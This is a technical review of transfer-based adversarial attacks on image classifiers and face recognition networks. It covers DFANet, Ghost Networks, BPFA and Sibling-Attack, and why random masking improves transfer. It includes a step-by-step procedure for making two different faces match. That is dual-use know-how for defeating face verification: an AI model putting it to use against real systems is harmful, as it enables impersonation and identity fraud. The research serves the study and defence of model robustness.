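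In the benchmark, an attack that combines PatchOut with ignoring the gradients that pass through the attention mechanism has an average success rate of 53.6% with ViT as surrogate. It fools PiT on 55.8% of images, Swin on 64.2% and VGG-16 on 69.3%. The average is the third-lowest of the ten attacks designed for transformers, the best of which reaches 75.6%. Wang and colleagues list no results for plain MI-FGSM on ViT or for PatchOut alone, so PatchOut's contribution is unknown. With the convolutional ResNet-50 as surrogate, an attack that masks blocks of the image in turn and accumulates the gradients averages 41.8%, only 3.5 points more than MI-FGSM.

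A transformer computes attention in several parallel units called heads, and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) drops some of them to create variants of each surrogate. It also rescales attention scores and mixes features in the layers between attention steps. It searches for the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next ones, whereas Ghost Networks sets one strength for each network based on its accuracy. The paper claims a substantial improvement over existing ensemble attacks on vision transformers. The attack combines three kinds of change, reweights the surrogates and enlarges the attack steps, so the overall improvement cannot be attributed to head dropping.

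The evidence for dropping weights in a transformer is more direct. With ViT as surrogate and a drop rate of 0.01, the targeted attack by Su and colleagues succeeds on 51.2% of images on average across ten convolutional networks, compared with 40.1% for clean feature mixup and 17.0% for an earlier self-ensemble attack designed for vision transformers. Linear layers occur throughout a ViT, and masking them alone gives a success rate of 63.9% over all 16 test networks, compared with 58.6% for masking only the normalisation layers and 65.2% for masking both.

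## Dropout in a face feature extractor during the attack

Zhong and Deng applied dropout to face feature extractors in a method they called DFANet (dropout face attacking network). They used drop rates of up to 0.1 and ran the attack for 1,500 steps, whereas Ghost Networks used rates of about 0.01 and ran for ten steps. They presented the idea of changing the surrogate at every step as new, although the Ghost Networks preprint had appeared two years earlier.

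### One step of DFANet

Write $o_i$ for the output of the network's $i$-th convolutional layer and $q$ for the drop rate. At every step of the attack, each convolutional layer gets a new mask:

$$\tilde{o}_i = M_i \odot o_i, \qquad M_{i,k} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-q).$$

A setting of 0.1 means that one unit in ten is dropped. The original text calls the setting a drop rate and notes that at zero the method reduces to the same attack without dropout. However, the original formula has the drop rate where $1-q$ stands here. Read literally, it would keep only one unit in ten at 0.1 and delete every unit at zero.

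To make two different people match, the attacker repeats the following steps:

1. Draw new masks for all convolutional layers.
2. Pass both photographs through the same masked network and compute the distance between their embeddings.
3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels of the source photograph, using the same masks in the backward pass.
4. Divide the gradient by its norm and add it to the running total from earlier steps.
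5. Move every pixel value one level against the sign of the total, and clip the image to the budget of 10.

Without momentum, the attacker skips step 4 and uses the sign of the current gradient, which turns the procedure into FIM on a changing network.

The mask should apply to both photographs because masking alone can move an embedding. Suppose two identical photographs produce the features (3, 4), which become (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length one. If a mask removes the second feature from only one photograph, its embedding becomes (1, 0), and the distance rises from 0 to 0.89. The attack would then work needlessly to cancel the effect of the mask. Applying the mask to both photographs keeps the distance at 0.

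The formula does not rescale the surviving units, so at a drop rate of 0.1 the average output of every convolutional layer falls by 10%. The masks are also much noisier than those in Ghost Networks. The standard deviation of a masked unit is a third of its average output, compared with about 8% for the Inception-v3 ghosts. A face extractor may tolerate more noise because the attack needs only the relative position of two embeddings, not a correct class. Neighbouring values in a feature map tend to be similar, so losing one in ten probably removes much less than a tenth of the information.

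### Gains over FIM, momentum and input diversity

Zhong and Deng tested dropout on the same three groups of networks that they used to compare surrogates. Within each group, the networks differed in training data, loss function or architecture. They added dropout to plain FIM, FIM with momentum, and FIM with momentum and input diversity. For input diversity, they shifted, rotated and scaled the source photograph at every step. The table gives hit rates in per cent, averaged over the twelve surrogate–target pairs in each group.

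| Attack | Different training data | Different loss | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIM | 27.8 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| FIM with dropout | 63.5 | 64.4 | 48.1 |
| Momentum | 39.1 | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| Momentum and dropout | 85.2 | 85.5 | 70.3 |
| Momentum and input diversity | 78.7 | 85.6 | 81.9 |
| Momentum, input diversity and dropout | 88.3 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

Dropout raises FIM's hit rate from 65.95% to 91.91% when the surrogate was trained on VGGFace2 and the target on WebFace. For the hardest pair in that group, with the surrogate trained on WebFace and the target on MS-Celeb-1M, dropout raises the rate from 4.95% to 25.82%.

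The gains from dropout are smaller when the attack already uses both momentum and input diversity, but dropout still improves the hit rate for all 36 pairs. On the hardest pair, it raises the hit rate from 50.22% to 64.00%, and the average gain in the three groups is between 5 and 10 points.

Whether dropout or input diversity is the better addition to momentum depends on the surrogate. Dropout does better in every comparison where the surrogate is a ResNet-50 trained with the softmax or triplet loss, while input diversity does better whenever the surrogate has another architecture. For example, when attacks transfer from MobileNet to ResNet-50, momentum succeeds on 85.94% of pairs with input diversity and 62.14% with dropout. Dropout may do worse on MobileNet because a compact network has fewer redundant units, which would also explain why MobileNet needed the lowest drop rate.

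Zhong and Deng also compared DFANet with the skip gradient method, which gives more weight to gradients that pass through a residual network's skip connections. This method changes the surrogate once and then leaves it fixed. They combined the skip gradient method with FIM and ran both attacks for 1,500 steps. The attacks were untargeted and used two public sets of face photographs, with an ArcFace network as the surrogate and nine other networks as targets. DFANet damaged recognition more, even though they had tuned the skip gradient method's main setting on one of the two test sets. A universal perturbation, which applies the same pattern to every photograph, was also less effective than DFANet, despite 40,000 steps of optimisation.

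### Unequal numbers of steps

DFANet took 1,500 steps in these experiments, but the FIM results match those from the earlier 13-step comparison to two decimal places. DFANet therefore used about 115 times as many gradient computations as FIM. Zhong and Deng do not state how many steps the momentum and input-diversity baselines took in the main tables.

For FIM, with or without momentum, the difference probably matters little, because neither version gained much from extra steps on the WebFace ResNet-50. The hit rate of the baseline with input diversity, however, rises with more steps. Adding dropout to this baseline makes it worse at the start of the attack, but the version with dropout then improves faster and eventually overtakes the one without. If the baseline in the main tables had only 13 steps, part of the reported gain comes from the extra computation.

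To test the drop rate, Zhong and Deng ran the attack with momentum and input diversity for 1,500 steps at each rate. For surrogates of all four architectures, the hit rate rose as the drop rate increased from zero, then fell. Dropout therefore helps at an equal number of steps if the rate is not too high, though the ablations don't establish how much.

Zhong and Deng attribute the peak to the balance between variety and accuracy that also limits Ghost Networks and DropConnect. The main experiments used dropout rates of 0.1 for ResNet-50 and SENet-50, 0.05 for Inception-ResNet and 0.025 for MobileNet. The curves for ResNet-50 and SENet-50, which share a block design, had similar shapes.

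An attacker with transfer-only access can't tune the dropout rate on the target. They could tune it on a separate network of their own, but the best rate for that network may not be the best for the target. The accuracy rule in Ghost Networks avoids this problem.

The number of steps and the drop rate are probably linked. A single gradient from a network with a tenth of its units missing is noisy, and it takes many such gradients for the noise to average out. With momentum, the running total after 1,000 steps combines gradients from 1,000 differently masked networks. This would explain why Ghost Networks, with drop rates about a tenth as high, gained from dropout in only ten steps, while DFANet's noisier masks slow the attack at first.

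### Distances on the surrogate and on the targets

Zhong and Deng picked 100 of the 10,000 face pairs and recorded the average distance between the embeddings after every step of the attack. The surrogate was the ResNet-50 trained on WebFace, and the targets were the ResNet-50 networks trained on the other three data sets.

With either FIM or momentum, the distance on the surrogate fell steadily. With dropout, input diversity or both, it also fell over the long run, but fluctuated widely from step to step. This is expected because a step that reduces the distance on a masked network may not reduce it on the full one.

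The attacks with dropout or input diversity ended with larger distances on the surrogate and smaller ones on the targets, so they fitted the surrogate less well and transferred better. The distances on the surrogate and the targets differed in every attack, but they were almost the same when the attack combined momentum, input diversity and dropout.

Zhong and Deng conclude that a smaller gap means better transfer. The gap alone can mislead, because random noise would barely change the distance on any network, so it would produce almost no gap but fool almost no target. The fall in the target distances is better evidence. That evidence comes from one surrogate and three targets with the same architecture and loss, so it does not show whether the gap also narrows between different architectures, where input diversity was the stronger technique.

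### Dropout with equal steps on other face networks

Two later studies by other researchers used DFANet as a baseline and gave every attack the same maximum number of steps. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2022) allowed 1,500 steps, and *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) allowed 200. The four networks in both studies were FaceNet, the compact MobileFace, and the residual networks IRSE50 and IR152. Both studies used a budget of 10 and thresholds corresponding to a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand.

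The table shows hit rates on pairs of LFW photographs, averaged over the twelve combinations of surrogate and target. The two studies introduced BPFA and Diverse Parameters Augmentation. SSA randomly changes the image in the frequency domain.

| Attack | 1,500 steps (2022) | 200 steps (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| FIM | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| FIM with dropout (DFANet) | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| FIM with BPFA | 33.3 | 36.5 |
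| SSA | 40.9 | 43.4 |
| FIM with input diversity | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Momentum and input diversity | 48.8 | – |
| Momentum, input diversity and dropout | 52.2 | – |
| Diverse Parameters Augmentation | – | 80.8 |

Dropout helps FIM in both studies. It more than doubled the average hit rate in the original experiments, but multiplied it by only about 1.4 in the other study. Different numbers of steps can't explain much of this gap, since FIM gains almost nothing from extra steps. The choice of networks may explain some of it. The drop rate may also contribute, because neither study reports the rate it used, and the original experiments found that the best rate varies with the architecture.

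Input diversity alone outperforms dropout alone by 9 to 12 points in these studies. In the 2022 experiment, it does better in eleven of the twelve combinations, all except the attack from IR152 to IRSE50. Dropout did best with ResNet-50 surrogates in the original experiments, but this result evidently does not extend to face networks in general.

Added to momentum and input diversity, dropout raises the 2022 average by 3.4 points. On LFW, it helps a little in all twelve combinations. On a second photo set, CelebA-HQ, the average gain is almost the same, but the individual gains vary widely. Dropout adds 7.5 to 14.0 points with IR152 as the surrogate and nothing with MobileFace.

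The two studies also suggest that 1,500 steps may be unnecessary when dropout is the only addition to FIM. DFANet does slightly better with 200 steps in the 2024 study than with 1,500 in the 2022 study, although the attacks may have differed in other settings. The steady improvement in the original ablation was for dropout combined with momentum and input diversity.

### Perturbing the features against the attack

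Beneficial perturbation feature augmentation (BPFA) also changes the surrogate at every step. It pushes the surrogate's inner activations in the direction that makes the attack harder, whereas dropout's random changes may help or hinder the attack. The name comes from an earlier defence, in which such a perturbation benefits the network by helping it resist an attack.

Write $\omega$ for the activations in a chosen layer and $L$ for the squared distance between the embeddings of the altered source photograph and the target photograph. At step $t$, BPFA changes the activations to

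$$\omega_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\omega} L_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If raising an activation would have increased the distance at the previous step, BPFA raises it, and otherwise it lowers it. The attacker then changes the pixels to reduce the distance despite this opposition. Only the altered source photograph passes through the perturbed network. The embedding of the target photograph comes from the original one, whereas DFANet masks the network for both.

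Computing the exact direction of greatest resistance would require an extra backward pass at every step. BPFA avoids this by reusing the gradient that the ordinary backward pass computed in the previous step. The first step has no earlier gradient to reuse, so it uses the unaltered network. Zhou and colleagues checked that the reused gradients increase the attacker's loss. Storing these gradients raises memory use by less than 1% when BPFA perturbs the convolutional layers.

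In the 2022 experiment, BPFA raises the average hit rate of plain FIM by 11.8 points, and dropout raises it by 8.3. The benefits of the two techniques overlap considerably. When the attack already uses momentum and input diversity, dropout adds 3.4 points and BPFA adds 5.0, but the two together add only 6.0, one point more than BPFA alone.

BPFA also helps in dodging attacks, for which the study set a looser threshold with a false acceptance rate of 1%. With FaceNet as the surrogate, adding BPFA to momentum, input diversity and dropout raised the success rate from 41.6% to 57.1% on IR152 and from 45.8% to 51.6% on MobileFace.

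A test of the step size $\eta$ gives some support to the idea that the method works mainly by opposing the attack. The hit rate rises with $\eta$ up to a point and then falls, presumably because large perturbations destroy features that the network needs. A negative $\eta$, which changes the activations to assist the attack, also improved transfer in some cases, but much less. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from varying the activations at all, as dropout does, and most of it from making the attack harder.

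Small differences in these results deserve caution. For the attack from FaceNet to MobileFace with all the techniques combined, the study reports 31.8% in one table and 34.7% in another. Some results are also identical for the two sets of photographs. With momentum and BPFA on MobileFace, for instance, the three hit rates are 36.5%, 94.0% and 15.1% on both LFW and CelebA-HQ, probably because of a copying mistake. The DFANet results are not duplicated in this way.

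### A surrogate with a second task

Dropout and BPFA vary a network trained on one task. In *Sibling-Attack*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2023) instead used a surrogate trained to recognise both identities and facial attributes. They reasoned that attribute recognition is close enough to face recognition to provide relevant gradients, but different enough to provide new ones.

The surrogate has shared lower layers that split into two branches, one per task. Each branch turns a photograph into a feature vector. The loss for a branch is one minus the cosine between the vectors of the altered source photograph and the target photograph, so the attack is meant to make the two faces similar in both identity and attributes.

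Adding the two losses could cause trouble because the gradients of the two branches may point in different directions. Sibling-Attack therefore alternates between the branches. It takes several small steps on one branch and saves the image after each. It then computes the other branch's gradient at each saved image and takes one step using a weighted sum of these gradients, with the most weight on the latest. Including the earlier gradients steadies the direction of the step, much as momentum does.

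Li and colleagues compared attribute recognition with other partner tasks on 1,000 pairs from each of two data sets, using two face networks, IR50 and ResNet101, as targets. The hit rate was 93.0% to 97.6% with attribute recognition, 73.4% to 78.2% with a second face recognition task, and 52.0% to 85.1% with two other face-related tasks. This supports the view that adding a different but related task helps more than adding another network of the same kind, although the success of each combination also depends on how well its networks were trained.

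The study doesn't list DFANet among its baselines, so these figures don't show whether Sibling-Attack is better than dropout. They also can't be compared with the averages for FaceNet, MobileFace, IRSE50 and IR152, because the targets differ. DFANet works with any trained convolutional face network, while Sibling-Attack needs one that has also learned attributes, which requires training photographs with attribute labels. Li and colleagues report especially large gains from Sibling-Attack on commercial services.

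### Retraining the surrogate

Diverse Parameters Augmentation (CVPR 2025) goes further by training new surrogates. The attacker trains one face network in two separate sessions, one starting from the published weights and the other from random weights. Each session lasts 35 epochs (passes through the training data). Both need a new classification layer with random weights, because developers often publish a face network without the layer they used in training.

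During each session, the attacker saves the network about every five epochs. Under the paper's selection rule, this yields 17 networks, including the original. The attack then applies BPFA-style perturbations to the activations of all 17, averages the networks' distances and takes an ordinary sign step. Over 200 steps, this requires 3,400 gradient computations per photograph, compared with 200 for a baseline with one surrogate.

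Zhou and colleagues measured how much each part contributes, using MobileFace as the starting network. The figures are percentage hit rates on LFW pairs.

| Surrogates | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network only | 5.3 | 73.4 | 7.5 |
| Original and final network of each session | 20.3 | 86.7 | 33.6 |
| All saved networks | 35.9 | 91.3 | 67.9 |
| All saved networks, with perturbed activations | 67.7 | 98.2 | 90.8 |

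Using networks saved during training roughly doubles the hit rate on FaceNet compared with using only the final ones, and saving them adds almost no work. Also perturbing the activations nearly doubles the rate on IR152. The combination works much better than BPFA on the original MobileFace alone, which reaches 15.8% on IR152 and 17.8% on FaceNet.

DFANet does poorly by comparison. With MobileFace as the surrogate, it succeeds on 7.0% of pairs against IR152 and 11.9% against FaceNet, barely more than FIM. Across all four surrogates, it ranks seventh of the nine attacks in the study. The most successful method with a single fixed network applies different random transformations to different blocks of the image. It averages 44.5%, far below the 80.8% for Diverse Parameters Augmentation.

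Varied weights may not account for the whole difference. The new networks were also trained on an additional data set, and in the original FIM experiments the choice of training data greatly changed a surrogate's hit rate. No baseline had an ensemble of the same size or the same extra training. The study also did not apply dropout to the saved networks, so it is unknown whether random masks would work as well there as the BPFA-style perturbations.

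LGV, a method from image classification, looks like a particularly weak baseline. It continues to train a network at a high learning rate and collects weights along the way. From MobileFace it reaches only 19.6% on IRSE50, whereas plain FIM reaches 73.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to LGV's use of one randomly chosen network per step, which they say makes the attack unstable. But DFANet also uses one random network per step and improves on FIM, so the cause may lie in how the collected networks were trained. For example, training with a new classification layer may have disturbed the original weights.

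Evidence from image classifiers suggests that Diverse Parameters Augmentation could be improved. It averages its surrogates with equal weights, and Wang and colleagues conclude in their 2026 benchmark that this is not the best way to combine surrogates. They also regard producing varied versions of a few base networks as a practical compromise between diversity and the amount of training required.

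### Evidence from 2026 on the choice of surrogate

The DFANet experiments used only surrogates with ordinary training. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that input diversity based on resizing improves transfer from such surrogates, but with adversarially trained ones it often makes transfer worse than in an attack without any diversity. If the same holds for face networks, the advantage of input diversity over dropout could shrink or disappear with an adversarially trained surrogate, although dropout might also reduce transfer in that case.

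The ranking of face networks as surrogates also changes with the attack. Of Zhong and Deng's four networks, each trained with a different loss function, ArcFace was the worst surrogate under plain FIM, with an average hit rate of 10.4%. With momentum, input diversity and dropout, it reached 89.0%, about level with the softmax and CosFace networks but behind the triplet network at 96.0%. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) used four face recognition networks as surrogates against a system that swaps faces in images, and ArcFace was the best of them. An attacker who picks a surrogate by its results under plain FIM may therefore reject a network that works well with a stronger attack.

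## Explanations of why random masking improves transfer

In a purely linear network, random masks give the attacker nothing on average. Suppose that layer $l$ multiplies its input by a matrix $W_l$, that an independent mask follows every layer, with the surviving units divided by $1-q$, and that the attacker wants to raise a weighted sum of the outputs with weights $a$. Write $R_l$ for the diagonal matrix that applies mask $l$ and the rescaling. The masked gradient is

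$$\hat g = W_1^{\top}R_1\,W_2^{\top}R_2\cdots W_L^{\top}R_L\,a .$$

Each $R_l$ equals the identity matrix on average, and the masks are independent, so the average of $\hat g$ is the ordinary gradient. On average, steps along the raw masked gradient would therefore raise a linear target's loss by as much as steps without masks. DFANet leaves out the rescaling, which shortens the average gradient but doesn't change its direction. Any gain in transfer must come from the sign step, non-linearity or the path the iterations take.

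### The sign step

A gradient-sign attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so masks can change its result even in a linear network. In an invented example, pixel 1 affects the loss through ten units that contribute 0.1 each, and pixel 2 through one unit that contributes 1.5 and nine that contribute −0.05 each. The totals are 1 and 1.05, so an ordinary sign step raises both pixels by one level.

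At a drop rate of 0.3, pixel 1's gradient stays positive unless the mask drops all ten units, which almost never happens. Pixel 2's gradient turns negative whenever the mask drops the large unit, which happens in about 30% of steps. On average, pixel 2 therefore moves up by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of a step, while pixel 1 moves up by almost a full step. The masked attack changes pixel 1 more, and pixel 1's effect comes from many units. Another network is plausibly more likely to share such an effect.

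This preference fades as the attack goes on. With a budget of 10 and steps of one level, pixel 1 reaches its limit after 10 steps and pixel 2 after about 25. After that, clipping keeps pixel 2 an average of 0.75 levels below its limit. DFANet runs 1,500 steps, by which point the two pixels have moved almost equally, so the sign step alone cannot explain its gains. The sign step would make a lasting difference only where most masks reverse the sign of a pixel's gradient.

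The Ghost Networks results are also evidence against the sign step being the main cause. Momentum and using ten new ghosts per step both combine gradients from different masks before taking the sign, which makes sign reversals rarer. Yet on Inception-v3, dropout improved transfer more with momentum than without it, and ten new ghosts per step worked better than one.

### What non-linearity adds

Much of the non-linearity in these networks comes from activation functions such as ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. If a ReLU unit receives 2 from one unit and −2.1 from another, its total input is −0.1, and it passes on neither a signal nor a gradient. A mask that drops the second contribution makes the input positive, so the unit passes on both. The gradient used in the attack step then includes a path from the pixels to the loss that is inactive in the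 full surrogate but may be active in a target.

A curved loss also changes the average. For one masked layer with activations $h_i$, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\tilde h)\big] \approx J(h) + \frac{q}{2(1-q)}\sum_i h_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial h_i^2}.$$

Averaging the loss over random masks adds a term that is strongly negative where the loss has a narrow peak with respect to individual units. An attacker who raises this average therefore tends to avoid such peaks.

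For face embeddings, the corresponding term discourages a particular kind of false match. Let $u$ be the difference between the two photographs' activations in the masked layer. Suppose that the later layers are linear, with a matrix $W$ whose columns are $w_i$, and ignore the scaling of embeddings to length one. If both photographs share the mask, the average squared distance is

$$\|Wu\|^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i u_i^2\,\|w_i\|^2 .$$

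Without masks, the attack can reach a distance of zero by making differences cancel. If two units differ by 3 and −3, and both feed one output with a weight of 1, the surrogate's embeddings agree, but a target that gave the second unit half the weight would have a gap of 1.5. Masking at a drop rate of 0.1 adds (9 + 9)/9 = 2 to the expected squared distance, so the attack keeps shrinking both differences. Unlike the effect of the sign step, the effect of masking does not fade in a long attack, because masking changes the attack's objective.

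### An implicit ensemble

The most common explanation is that the masked networks act as an ensemble and prevent overfitting. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Ghost Samples* (Zhao, Mou and colleagues, 2023) uses the earlier analogy between an attack and ordinary training, in which the surrogate corresponds to the training data. On this view, changing the mask at every step resembles data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its examples to help it generalise.

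The results for Ghost Networks and DFANet fit this view, especially the finding that DFANet's perturbations matched the surrogate less closely and the targets more closely.

A weakness of the explanation is that all the masked networks share one set of weights, so averaging can remove only the part of the gradient that changes from mask to mask. In the earlier rough model of overfitting, each network's gradient had a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3 (squared length 9), which gave an alignment of 0.1. If 5 of that 9 stays the same under every mask, averaging ten masked networks cuts the squared private length to 5.4 and raises the alignment to 0.125, and no number of masks can raise it above 0.13. Averaging ten separately trained networks would raise it to 0.23.

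The permanent part may be smaller in practice. With equal computation during the attack, thirty ghosts of one ResNet-50 transferred better than three separately trained ones. If the attack worked like a plain average, the permanent part would have to be below about 2.8 out of 9 to explain this result.

The ensemble explanation is also rather loose. Almost any random change to a network produces an ensemble if the network stays accurate enough, so by itself the explanation does not show which kind of change works best or why masking normalisation layers worked so much better than masking the final layer.

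### Sampling from a posterior

A Bayesian version of the ensemble account specifies which networks the attacker should sample. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so even someone who knows a target's architecture and training data cannot know its weights. The posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ describes how plausible each set of weights $\theta$ is, given the training data $D$. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat the target's weights as approximately a random draw from this posterior. The best perturbation then solves

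$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[\,p(y \mid x+\delta,\theta)\,\big].$$

An iterative attack can approximate the average by sampling different weights at each step, which takes no more computation than attacking one network.

The Bayesian argument assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture, its training data and the strength of its weight decay, a penalty on large weights that serves as the prior. Under that assumption, the target belongs to the family of networks that the posterior covers. Someone attacking a commercial face service would rarely know any of these things. When the architecture is unknown, Gubri's group averages over several candidates and treats them as equally plausible.

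Gubri's group samples weights with cSGLD, which divides training into cycles. Each cycle begins with a high learning rate so the weights can move to a new region. It ends with a low rate and added noise, while the attacker saves the weights at regular intervals. For I-FGSM on ImageNet with a per-pixel budget, an attacker needed about 4.3 separately trained networks to match the cSGLD samples against targets of the same architecture. Training those networks took 2.5 times as much computation as cSGLD.

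Transfer can evidently improve by a large amount even when the target violates the assumptions and does not match the posterior. With the same amount of computation, cSGLD improved transfer within an architecture by 1.6 to 82.0 points, depending on the data set and attack. Between architectures, the change ranged from −2.3 to 83.2 points.

A 2016 proof by Gal and Ghahramani connects dropout to this account. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) summarises the proof as showing that dropout is equivalent to a Bayesian approximation in a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The proof concerns networks trained with dropout, but Ghost Networks puts masks in many places where training had none. Some of its classifiers were trained with a dropout layer, and masks from that layer can most plausibly be called posterior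 samples, but switching it on during the attack did not improve transfer.

Much cruder random changes to the weights do improve transfer. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) added independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to all the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The table gives average attack success rates (%) on six other CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 4.

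| Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Trained network with Gaussian noise | 36.2 | 57.4 |
| Fine-tuned network with Gaussian noise | 47.0 | 79.0 |
| Fine-tuned network with SWAG noise | 50.7 | 83.4 |

The noise in the second row depends on the training data only through its centre, yet it adds 14.3 points to I-FGSM. Random variation in the weights can therefore help even if it resembles the true posterior only slightly. The noise also adds 5.7 points to FGSM, and that gain cannot depend on the path of the iterations because FGSM takes a single step.

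Fine-tuning makes the network tolerate the noise. At each training step, the method finds the small weight change that would raise the training loss most, then adjusts the weights so that the loss stays low even after that change. With slightly weaker noise, fine-tuning raised the test accuracy of the worst of 100 noisy networks from 90.59% to 91.91%. SWAG also estimates the shape of the noise from the course of training, which adds 4.4 points to I-FGSM, compared with 21.6 for fine-tuning. Keeping the samples accurate therefore seems to matter more than modelling the posterior closely.

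On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8, the full method raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v3 from 15.6% to 73.1%, compared with 45.8% for LGV.

The available comparison with dropout is indirect. In 105 of 120 cases, cSGLD alone transferred better than a single network combined with Ghost Networks, input diversity or the skip gradient method, which are all applied during the attack. Retrained samples are thus usually more effective than these techniques, but these results do not isolate dropout's effect or show how it compares with other ways of sampling a posterior. Adding cSGLD to the three techniques raised their success rates by 3.8 to 56.2 percentage points.

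In 2020, Carbone and colleagues raised the theoretical objection that the average gradient should vanish under the true posterior, leaving the attacker no direction to follow. Gubri and colleagues found that gradients vanished less often with cSGLD than with ordinary surrogates. With two other sampling methods on MNIST, between 60.6% and 86.6% of individual gradients vanished before any averaging, so the theory does not seem to explain most of the vanishing there either.

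### Weaker interactions between pixels

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) look at the perturbation instead of the surrogate. They propose that a perturbation transfers poorly if its parts work only in combination, because the combination is likely to depend on details of the surrogate.

Their measure comes from game theory. Divide the perturbation into units, which may be single pixels or larger squares. Let $v(S)$ be the effect on the surrogate's output when the attacker applies only the units in the set $S$. The interaction between units $a$ and $b$ is

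$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S\cup\{a,b\}) - v(S\cup\{a\}) - v(S\cup\{b\}) + v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ is a random set of the other units, with every size equally likely. If $a$ alone raises the loss by 1, $b$ alone raises it by 2 and the two together raise it by 5, their interaction with no other units present is 2.

Wang's group varied the settings of an attack on four ImageNet classifiers and found that perturbations with smaller interactions transferred better. They then subtracted a penalty on interactions from the attacker's objective, dividing each image into a 16-by-16 grid to save computation. With a budget of 16, the penalty raised the success rate of DenseNet-201 perturbations against Inception-v4 from 37.6% to 63.0%.

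This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty does something else as well. The average interaction between units has a simple form,

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega\setminus\{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\varnothing)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ contains all $n$ units. Penalising this quantity rewards a perturbation that still works with any one square missing, and squares that work alone. The penalty therefore resembles random masking of the perturbation, and its success fits an explanation based on masking equally well. It can also reduce transfer between close relatives. Added to the skip gradient method, it lowered the success rate from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 from 98.5% to 94.3%, perhaps because the two networks share complicated patterns too.

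### What the interaction proofs assume

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extend the account to Ghost Networks and eleven other methods. They approximate the loss by a quadratic function with second-derivative matrix $H$, so the interaction between units $a$ and $b$ is about $\delta_a H_{ab}\,\delta_b$. Summing over all $a$ and $b$, including $a = b$, gives $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which measures how strongly the loss curves along the perturbation $\delta$.

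In this approximation, they prove that iterative attacks produce larger interactions than a single step. An attack that takes infinitely many tiny steps of total size $\beta$ multiplies the gradient's component along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $(e^{\beta\lambda}-1)/\lambda$, whereas one step of size $\beta$ multiplies every component by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the iterative attack multiplies the component along a direction with curvature 2 by 3.19 and the component along a direction with no curvature by 1. If the gradient has equal components in these two directions, and both perturbations are scaled to length one, the total interaction is 1.82 for the iterative attack and 1 for the single step.

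The proofs require a cross-entropy loss and assume that the perturbation does not switch any ReLU unit on or off. They generally omit clipping and the sign operation. Without switching, a ReLU network is linear up to the softmax, so the proofs exclude a non-linearity through which masks could well improve transfer.

Linking interactions to transfer requires further assumptions. Zhang's group shows that, under certain conditions, a one-step perturbation has smaller interactions if the surrogate spreads its probability more evenly over the wrong classes. The group then assumes that different networks usually rank different wrong classes second, so a perturbation that favours no particular wrong class should transfer better. This seems to conflict with the finding by Waseda's group that most fooled targets make the same mistake as the surrogate.

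The 2022 paper gives no separate proof for dropout. It cites the theorem by Zhang, Li and colleagues about interactions between units that the mask can drop, whereas the explanation of transfer concerns perturbed pixels. The theorem's reasoning is that a pattern disappears when dropout removes any unit it needs. For example, if two units interact only in the presence of ten others, all ten survive 35% of the time at DFANet's drop rate of 0.1, but 89% of the time at the rate of 0.012 that Ghost Networks used for Inception-v4. The theorem also assumes that most contributions from patterns of different sizes have the same sign.

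A further difficulty is that Ghost Networks divides the surviving units by $1-q$, while the theorem leaves them unchanged. If a pattern's effect is the product of its units' activations, this rescaling exactly cancels the average reduction from masking. The argument might therefore suit DFANet, which does not rescale, better than Ghost Networks.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that masking a share $\alpha$ of $n$ input variables removes all interactions that depend on more than $(1-\alpha)n-2$ other variables and affects the simplest ones only slightly. For example, masking 10 of 100 variables completely removes only the interactions that depend on more than 88 others. This supports the idea that masking mainly suppresses complicated patterns, but masking a small share of the variables is guaranteed to remove very few of them completely.

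### Flatter maxima

Qin and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the shape of the loss around the final image. An ordinary attack may stop on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss, and a small change in the network can move that peak away from the image. The same change makes little difference if the peak is broad.

Suppose one peak in the surrogate's loss has a height of 10 and falls by $4d^2$ at distance $d$, while another has a height of 8 and falls by $0.5d^2$. If the target has the same peaks shifted by 1.5, an image at the surrogate's narrow peak has a loss of 1 on the target, and an image at the broad peak has a loss of about 6.9. If the shift is only 0.5, the image at the narrow peak has the higher loss, 9 compared with about 7.9. Flatness should therefore matter more when the surrogate and target differ more.

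Qin's group tested whether RAP finds flatter regions by moving the finished adversarial examples in random directions and plotting the surrogate's loss. The loss changed less for examples made with RAP than for those made with I-FGSM, momentum or input diversity alone.

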